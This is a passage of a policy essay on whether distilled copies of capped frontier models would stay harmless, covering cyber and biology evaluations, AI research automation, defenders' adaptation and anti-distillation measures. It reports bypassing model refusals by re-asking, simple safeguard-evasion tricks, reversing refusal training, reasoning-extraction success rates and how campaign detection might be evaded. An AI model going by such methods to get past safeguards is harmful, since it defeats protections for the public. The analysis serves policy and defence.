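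Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading American models, and weakest at the most dangerous task. But a success rate of one in ten is still enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 88%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. At that price, 20 attempts would cost less than $1,000. However, failed attempts on a real network can alert its owner, and The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms.

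These figures are also several months old. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the test. In November, Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. This is plausible, because a student model can learn only from its teacher's outputs, and American companies try to stop their models from writing exploits. But Kimi K3 is a poor test of the idea, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it learned from American models, and it is far larger than anything a few dozen chips could train. A proper experiment would distil student models of several sizes from one teacher and test them all on the same cyber range. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published one.

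A student model might also acquire hacking skill from training on harmless tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that this skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of models getting better at programming and autonomous work in general. If so, a group could distil a student on ordinary programming tasks, which no provider would refuse, and then use reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher model, to train it to break into practice networks.

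### What happens to the safeguards

AI companies have become better at making their models refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely.

Very little of this protection passes to a student model. Monitoring and account limits are part of the company's service, so a group that runs its own model has no provider to watch or ban it. A student can learn to refuse by imitating a teacher's refusals, but whoever trains it can delete those from the training data. Even if some remain, people with a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to AISI.

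Safeguards on open-weight models did little to hinder AISI's own evaluators. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but the evaluators got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation.

The teacher's refusals can still leave a gap in the student's abilities. If the teacher won't write exploits, the copier has none to train the student on, and must fill the gap itself or find another teacher. Filling it is easier in hacking, where a computer can score the practice, than in laboratory biology.

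### Helping to make a pathogen

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making weapons people already know how to make, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's evidence from outside, explains that a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised experts needed to make a novel weapon.

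In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to its September system card, it also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. MCNAIR reports that Anthropic placed the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 too, relying heavily on tests run by people. Anthropic had called its similar judgement about the earlier Mythos 5 much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

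"Treated as" describes a precaution and doesn't mean that anyone has shown the model is capable of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice across the industry. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a direct test, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is a much better test than a written exam because it includes the manual work, where novices are likely to fail.

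But a trial of this size can miss a large effect. If it compared two equal groups and AI help doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, the usual statistical test would miss the improvement about six times in ten. The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a model. The models tested are now well over a year old, and anyone can download a better one today.

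A distilled student would probably lose more capability in biology than in hacking, since small students lose factual knowledge faster than reasoning skill. But larger students lose less factual knowledge, and their owners could let them search published papers. A copier interested only in virology could also train the student on narrow data, which transfers knowledge much better than general conversation does, provided the teacher answered the virology questions.

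Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Anthropic's best model, gives a rough idea of how much can change slightly below the frontier. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. But Anthropic doesn't describe Sonnet 5 as a distilled model, and it tested the model with its original training intact.

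AISI has compared open-weight and closed models only on hacking, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It has not published a similar comparison for biology, and no public trial appears to have tested a distilled model with novices in a laboratory.

Developers could try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by removing selected data before training. In October, AISI found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). If the same is true of language models, distillation could restore the missing knowledge, because it is also a form of further training.

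### Doing AI research

A distilled model that is skilled at hacking or biology stays below the capped frontier, but one that can do AI research could help its owner invent better methods and train a model that passes it. That would undermine the case for tolerating distilled copies, which assumes that hidden groups will invent very little.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In July, the company found that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 but "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

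Those findings are compatible. Suppose that the share of the work that AI leads, s, takes no time at all, and that the rest takes as long as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s at 26%, research goes about 1.35 times as fast, and at 90% it would go ten times as fast. The calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74% and the time people spend supervising. But it shows why AI can take over a quarter of the work without transforming the pace of research, and why automating the last part of the work increases that pace the most.

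A copied research model would also weaken the MIRI draft's limits on research, since its owner would need few human experts, leaving inspectors few to interview or reward for informing. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that these limits would be harder to verify if the skill became widespread. Barnett adds that such models could drive rapid progress through inference alone, which doesn't count toward any limit on training.

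The hardware limit wouldn't prevent this either. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 6.4×10^10 operations to produce a token, so 16 H100s could in principle produce 250,000 tokens a second. If delays in moving data cut that to a tenth, the cluster could still run 500 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second. The copies' experiments would need some of the same chips, and 500 mediocre researchers may accomplish less than one good one, but inspectors couldn't persuade any of the copies to inform on the group.

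By Gan's formula and the figures used earlier, a follower that does a tenth as much research as the rival state in the example needs about 28 months to reach a halted frontier. If copied research models increased its research tenfold, it would reach the frontier in 12 months and then continue past it. In that case, hidden distillation would no longer be harmless copying, even if every student model started out worse than its teacher.

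It is unknown how much research skill a distilled student keeps, and neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have tested one on AI research. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on all of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was further behind on long exercises than on short ones, although AISI considers the evidence from the long exercises weaker. A research project is longer than either, so a small student might lose track of its work well before it discovered anything. But much of the work is programming, which students learn well.

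A student model also has few safeguards against machine-learning research to lose, because such work is legal and ordinary, and providers sell their models partly for it. A company that wanted to stop customers from using its model for forbidden research would have to distinguish that research from the permitted kind, and it could not check what a hidden group did with its own copy.

### How the date of the halt changes the answer

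If a halt had begun in August 2025, when MIRI was drawing up its limits, the best models would have been unable to complete even The Last Ones. In biology, they would have been close to the models that made no detectable difference in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Claude's share of Anthropic's research was still below 1% six months later. Copies of those models would have been a nuisance, and possibly worse in the hands of experts, but MIRI's premise was reasonable.

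The premise that the frozen capabilities are not yet dangerous is much harder to defend for a halt in December 2026. The best models can take over a hardened network for less than $200, and their developer rates them at the top of its scale for hacking. In biology, nobody can rule out that they could seriously help someone make known weapons. The models cannot yet replace human AI researchers, so the premise may still hold for superintelligence, which is MIRI's main concern. But Barnett's definition requires a model to meet only one of its conditions, and the latest hacking results make it hard to say confidently that no model does.

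The timing can be worked out for a group that only copies. Take the follower from the earlier example, six months behind a frontier that gains one unit of capability a month. Suppose that some absolute harm becomes possible at level H, and that the halt comes k months after the frontier passes H. The frontier then stops k units above H. With no research of its own, the follower closes its gap at the rate δ ≈ 0.133, so it reaches H after

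ln(6 / k) / δ months

for any k between 0 and 6.

| When the halt comes | Copies become dangerous, months after the halt | Months after the frontier first became dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Before the frontier reaches H | never | – |
| 1 month after | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 months after | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| 3 months after | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| 4 months after | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 months after | 0 | 6.0 |

Without a halt, the copies would become dangerous six months after the frontier did. A halt one month after the frontier becomes dangerous more than doubles that interval, but a halt four months after adds only a month. Most of the benefit is lost well before the copies reach the dangerous level. Real distillation is less smooth than this formula, and a small student model may never reach that level if its teacher is only slightly above it.

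A halt well below H would give up useful models for a margin that might prove unnecessary, and MIRI's researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. H also differs between harms, so no single date suits all of them. A halt in early 2026 would have come before models could take over Zero Energy but after companies could no longer rule out that their models would help with biological weapons.

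Governments also cannot wait until they see the frontier pass H. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return and that people may recognise one only afterwards, so governments should act early. Testing adds further delay. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the second week of November and published the results on 1 December, after OpenAI had released the model. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to hold for much longer. If drafters want a dangerous test result to trigger the halt, they should set the trigger some way below the level they fear, because k will already have started to grow by the time anyone publishes the result.

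## Whether defenders can use the delay

If copies of a dangerous model arrive months after the original, everyone else has those months to prepare. Several researchers think society can cope with the spread of dangerous capabilities if defenders see them coming and start early. Their argument was about a world where AI keeps improving. A halt would both help and hurt defenders.

### Access, performance and the buffer

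Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens as training gets cheaper. Better hardware gives more operations per dollar, and better methods give more performance per operation. They combine the two:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computation, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts operations into the model's performance p. Both functions rise over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

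This has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described for training data. Any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect). Any given budget also achieves more, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first (the performance effect).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability appears at a performance of 100. A large company has reached 100, a smaller one 70 and a hobbyist 40. If better methods and chips add 30 to each, the smaller company gets the capability, but the large one is at 130. After another 30, the hobbyist has it too and the large company is at 160. Whenever somebody new gets the capability, the large company has a better model to defend with, which it could use, for example, to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit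 them.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner named the interval the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner thinks governments should use this time to adapt instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely. Any given capability gets cheaper to build over time, so a government trying to deny it to everyone would have to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

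Toner would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and modest delays in releasing models. Many of the defences she suggests don't involve AI, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and plans for recovering from a large cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also defines adaptation broadly, as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. A hospital with good backups has adapted in this sense even if it can't keep attackers out.

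In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restrictions on access gain a few months at most, and that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a policy that relied only on them. They also note that, for years, programs have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these programs, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

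But Kapoor and Narayanan also hold that organisations adopt AI slowly, which is a problem for anyone counting on defenders to use the delay. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. A criminal can use a new model on the day he gets it, while a hospital may first need a budget, a supplier and a weekend when it can shut down its systems.

### What a halt does to the defenders' lead

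Pilz and colleagues discuss performance ceilings, which resemble a halt. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate program is hardly more useful. Leaders at such a ceiling gain little from further progress, while the access effect continues and followers catch up.

They analyse ceilings set by the task or the technology, not by a treaty, but the same reasoning should apply. If a treaty froze the large company in the example at 130, the smaller company and the hobbyist could still approach 130 by distillation, and the large company would have nothing better to defend with.

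Defenders would keep three advantages. They had the frontier models first, they have already made some repairs, and they have far more chips. Pilz and colleagues expect the advantage in chips to persist near a ceiling, because leaders can run many more copies of a model. A company with 100,000 chips has 6,250 times as many as a group with 16.

A halt also gives defenders a fixed level of capability to prepare for. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and each run of the best model has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. After 100 runs, defenders will have missed about 366 flaws. After 500 runs they will have missed about seven, and after 1,000 probably none. If they repair everything they find, an attacker with a copy of the same model will find almost nothing. Without a halt, the next model may find flaws that the old one could never find, and defenders must start again. Even under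 a halt, defenders would never finish completely, because real flaws vary in difficulty and programmers keep adding new ones.

The same applies to slower repairs. If defenders need 24 months to deal with a new capability and copies arrive after six, society is exposed for 18 months. If the frontier produces another such capability every six months, three of these periods overlap at any time for as long as that pace continues. After a halt, the frontier produces no more such capabilities, and the last period ends within two years. The newest capabilities also take longer to spread. In the earlier example of a follower that only copies, a capability reached one month before the halt takes 14.4 months to reach the copies, which shortens the exposure to under ten months.

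These calculations assume that a repair exists. Scher and colleagues doubt this and give three reasons for not relying on defence. AI may make it cheap to carry out some attacks that nobody can feasibly defend against, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a time, for example before all critical infrastructure has been hardened against hacking. And a superintelligence might invent new kinds of weapon.

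Scher and colleagues use this argument to show that the world needs a halt. While a halt holds, a superintelligence's inventions are no longer a worry. The other two worries remain, because a copy of an existing model could be enough for either. Their argument against relying on defence is therefore weaker when used against tolerating copies, but it still applies to any harm that defenders can't repair quickly or at all.

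Hidden AI research is the clearest example of a harm that preparation doesn't address. Hospitals and software companies can't install anything that would stop a group from using copied models to build a better one. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

There has already been one test of a buffer, in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated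 tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

The defenders used those months to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Outsiders can't easily tell how many they fixed, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without announcing it. Outsiders can follow only the flaws in open-source software, which Anthropic lists in a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed by 8 September, shortly before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. Over the next eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

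Figures from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, make the programme look somewhat worse than it is. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked them against Anthropic's own dashboard, which also counts fixes that the maintainers of open-source programs released without replying to Anthropic. These were the totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had listed | 37,966 | 100% |
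| Outside security firms had checked | 6,376 | 17% |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Maintainers had patched | 629 | 1.7% |
| The ledger marked as fixed | 217 | 0.6% |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or roughly 90 a month since April. At this pace, the remaining 4,458 would take about four years to patch. That estimate is probably too long, because the maintainers of many projects had only recently received their reports. Some reports also don't require a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

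Defenders mainly lack people to check the flaws that models find. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to more than 85% in 2026. By October Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000. A halt would therefore do little harm to defenders' search for flaws, since they already find more than they can handle. It might hurt repairs more, because a better model could check its own findings and write more reliable fixes.

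Fixing flaws seems to go faster when the organisation that finds them also has the authority to fix them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for its own systems, though a "security issue" can be much less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker in. Careful checking also helps. A small scanning project run by Cornelißen's site verifies each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Verifying each flaw limits how many the project can report.

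Defenders may have less time to repair a particular flaw than the lag between models suggests. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, and 45 days for other flaws.

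Anthropic concedes that some repairs take longer, particularly in critical infrastructure, and will agree on separate timetables for them. Even then, a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version.

So far attackers seem to have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful defence would also leave few flaws exploited, and until September few attackers could have had a comparable model.

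Those who favour adaptation are probably right about browsers, large cloud services and other software that professionals maintain and update automatically. A halt would strengthen their case, since each repair would help protect against every copy of the most capable models allowed under the cap. Scher and colleagues have the better argument about hospitals, small companies and power grids with old equipment. Some of these will take years to repair flaws that attackers with a copied model could exploit within months.

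### Replacing cryptography

Cryptography has fewer parts to repair than ordinary software, but nearly everything on the internet depends on it. If a frontier model found a mathematical weakness in a widely used method, someone with a copy of the model might find it too, so defenders would have to replace the method first.

Replacements already exist for many of the cryptographic methods now in use, which makes this a favourable case for defenders. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematical problems from the methods they replace, so a weakness in the old methods wouldn't necessarily affect them. Large technology companies have begun switching, and Anthropic's *Security* page lists a joint statement of 2 December 2026 on the transition.

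A halt would make the replacement safer because it would have to withstand only the models that already exist, although people could keep using those models to look for weaknesses for years. If a company used a model it never released to find a weakness, outsiders couldn't distil that model.

However, large technology companies can change their own servers and software much faster than the rest of the world can. A factory's controllers may be unable to run the new encryption methods, in which case its owner would have to replace the hardware. Switching methods also can't protect messages already intercepted and stored. If a weakness in the old method allowed decryption, an attacker could read those messages once a capable enough copy became available. The delay can therefore help defenders protect most future communications, but it only postpones the harm from exposing old secrets.

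### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, better models may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein-structure prediction program might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A defender with the best model could therefore lose to an attacker with a weaker copy, and if a treaty froze the frontier, the defender could not expect a better model.

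But besides a model, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at these points. One proposal, which Toner and Pilz et al. also mention, is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Before shipping an order, the manufacturer compares it with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening works however good the customer's AI model is, unless the model helps him disguise the order.

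Screening has to cover nearly every DNA seller. If nine in ten companies screened their orders, a customer who approached ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one that didn't. He might also divide a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none saw the whole, or make the DNA himself on a laboratory machine. Governments can deal with these gaps by requiring all sellers to screen, letting them compare suspicious orders and applying the same rules to the machines. A halt would give governments time to do this, and none of it requires a better AI model.

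A halt also would not necessarily stop attackers' tools from improving. The MIRI draft permits specialised AI for beneficial uses, and biological tools can take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, the protein-predicting program, took about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the draft begins to require approval. Unless the treaty had separate rules for such tools, people could keep improving them throughout the halt, and some of the improvements might help customers disguise dangerous orders.

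Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, so a halt now would come well into that period. For those pathogens, complete screening, vaccines and early detection could still prevent many deaths, so the months before copies of the models spread are valuable. For a new pathogen with no vaccine, Scher and colleagues are probably right that defence can't be the main protection. A single successful attack could cause a catastrophe, and doctors might have to develop a treatment after the pathogen had begun to spread.

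## Controlling access to the teacher models

Keeping copiers from collecting a strong model's answers is one way to slow them down and give defenders more time. AI companies already try to do this, partly to protect their business and partly to prevent misuse. A halt would make these efforts more important.

While developers keep releasing better models, the answers a copier has collected from older ones go out of date. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that when it released a new Claude model while MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Once a treaty halts frontier development, no new model makes the old answers obsolete, so an answer saved in the first month is still worth training on in the fifth year. The MIRI draft also lets existing models stay in service, so each of them remains a possible teacher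 for as long as the treaty lasts.

Controlling access can lengthen the delay before copies become dangerous, but it can't stop a copier from passing the capped frontier through its own research. In the earlier example, where the frontier halts one month after becoming dangerous, a follower that only copies needs 13.4 months to reach the dangerous level. It would need 27 months if access controls halved the speed at which it closes the gap.

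### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and its reply. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, programming and skill at using software tools.

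By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic had detected campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gave counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
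| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. According to Anthropic, the company used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models.

These counts overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up answers it already had. But the counts also leave out attempts to distill other companies' models, because Anthropic can see only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate attempt, beginning in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

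In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategies. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both American models came out months after the original R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions.

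China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the technique as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for a state newspaper, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the agencies published no evidence.

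Observers outside China also question how much these models owe to distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek made far fewer of the February exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among China's best. DeepSeek may have distilled little more than its competitors do. Elon Musk testified this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to measure how much distillation contributes before governments impose strict rules.

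Anthropic's September figures weaken the example of DeepSeek, since 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is more than a minor effort. But they don't settle Sokhansanj's question, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it competes with the companies it accuses, so an independent test would be more convincing.

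The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a more relaxed conclusion from the same accusations. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said on the day the advisory appeared. He was applying the argument about the ceiling to a frontier that is still moving.

### Hiding the reasoning

Copiers particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer. The leading American companies therefore show customers a summary of the reasoning and hide the full text.

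Anthropic has tested how well showing summaries instead of a model's full reasoning protects against distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's defences, gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%. The report doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it isn't clear how much of its skill came from Claude.

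Researchers disagree about whether the difference lasts. Javaheri and colleagues trained one copy of a small Llama model on full reasoning and another on material derived from summaries. The second copy did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning both performed essentially the same on two hard mathematics tests. The result was similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. But O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found students trained on exact reasoning kept an advantage in programming and defensive security, even after some reinforcement learning.

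Both results may be right. Javaheri and colleagues worked with small models and with mathematics, which especially suits reinforcement learning. OpenAI's student models had only light reinforcement learning on more complicated tasks. A copier working from summaries probably has to do more training of its own. That is a modest obstacle for a hidden group if extensive reinforcement learning takes 16 H100s a couple of weeks, as estimated earlier.

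Hiding the reasoning text doesn't protect it if customers can get the model to reveal it. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's testers succeeded in 54.0% of their attempts with GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about 1,850 attempts to obtain 1,000 pieces of reasoning from the older model and about 500,000 from the newer one. These rates apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, and copiers keep looking for others.

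This protection has drawbacks for ordinary users. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If they see less of it, a faulty agent may run longer before anyone stops it. Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that its newest models have already reasoned about, which has forced some developers to change their software.

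A company can also refuse to answer any questions about a dangerous subject. According to Anthropic, Z.ai wanted to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Javaheri and colleagues consider refusal a sensible trade-off in fields such as hacking, although it inconveniences people who do legitimate security work. Refusal has two weaknesses as a defence against copying. Z.ai switched to less protected models, including an older Claude. Anthropic also found in its own research that a student model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

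### Checking customers and spotting campaigns

Verifying customers makes it harder for someone copying a model to pose as thousands of people. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened its checks on educational, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. These checks delay honest customers and reduce their privacy, and some have no document that the company accepts.

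Nobody seems to have published a test of how many false identities these checks stop. Anthropic's experience suggests that banning accounts without identifying their owner achieves little. When it banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them at once. Identity checks also don't stop real customers from reselling access or other people from using stolen accounts.

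A provider can instead look for suspicious behaviour. A single request rarely reveals that someone is copying the model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, lists the usual methods of collecting training data and notes that all of them also have harmless uses. For example, a student asking for the steps of a proof looks just like a company collecting proofs. Copying is much easier to detect when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill.

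Anthropic uses both approaches. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some of them within two hours of the start of an attack, according to 许. It also runs a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, but on a popular service even that low rate can affect many requests. If customers sent a billion harmless requests in a month and copiers sent a million extraction attempts, a classifier that caught every attempt and wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand would block a million of each. Since 24 September, customers have also had to pay for requests that this classifier blocks, which discourages repeated attempts but also charges customers for harmless requests blocked by mistake.

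Javaheri and colleagues think that detection across many requests is the most promising defence, though they suspect that companies mostly use it to identify campaigns after the fact. Anthropic did catch MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. But campaigns by large companies are the easiest to notice because they involve huge numbers of requests in a short time. A small group that needs far fewer answers and has the whole halt to collect them might never produce an unusual amount of traffic.

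Sharing warnings between companies helps against copiers who move from one provider to another, as Z.ai did. The three agencies recommend it because the campaigns they describe are spread over several providers and cloud platforms. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Competitors may hesitate to coordinate because antitrust law could treat some cooperation as collusion, and Sokhansanj suggests guidance or legislation to protect them. Sharing also means that one company's mistake could get ordinary customers banned everywhere. As with identity checks, companies have described what they share but not how many campaigns sharing has stopped.

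### Marking and altering answers

Watermarking means choosing words so that a text contains a faint statistical pattern, which its author can detect later. At best, a watermark provides evidence after someone has collected or learned from the text, for example if inspectors seize training data and want to know where it came from. It doesn't prevent the copying itself. If the provider applies it well, readers shouldn't notice a difference. But Javaheri and colleagues note that such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases the text, so a watermark would mainly identify copiers who don't rephrase it.

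A more aggressive idea is to alter the answers so that a student learns less from them. Antidistillation sampling does this by making the teacher choose words likely to harm a student's training. Javaheri and colleagues tested it with a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion, at three strengths that lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

All three settings made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings were almost as good as one distilled from unaltered answers, and better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, essentially because the teacher had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to impose on its customers.

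The three agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected copiers, which would spare most customers. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, which is more dangerous than a refusal, especially in medicine or engineering. The same experiments suggest that a copier who continues training with reinforcement learning would lose little.

### How much data is enough

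Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that its new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence early. Reuters reported in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the estimate refers to the reasoning tokens distillers extract, which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100.

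Whether that is enough depends on how much data a student needs. DeepSeek trained its students on 800,000 examples, while Gudibande and colleagues taught a model much of a narrow skill with 6,000. A hidden group would probably want a number between these, though the most difficult skills of today's models may take more.

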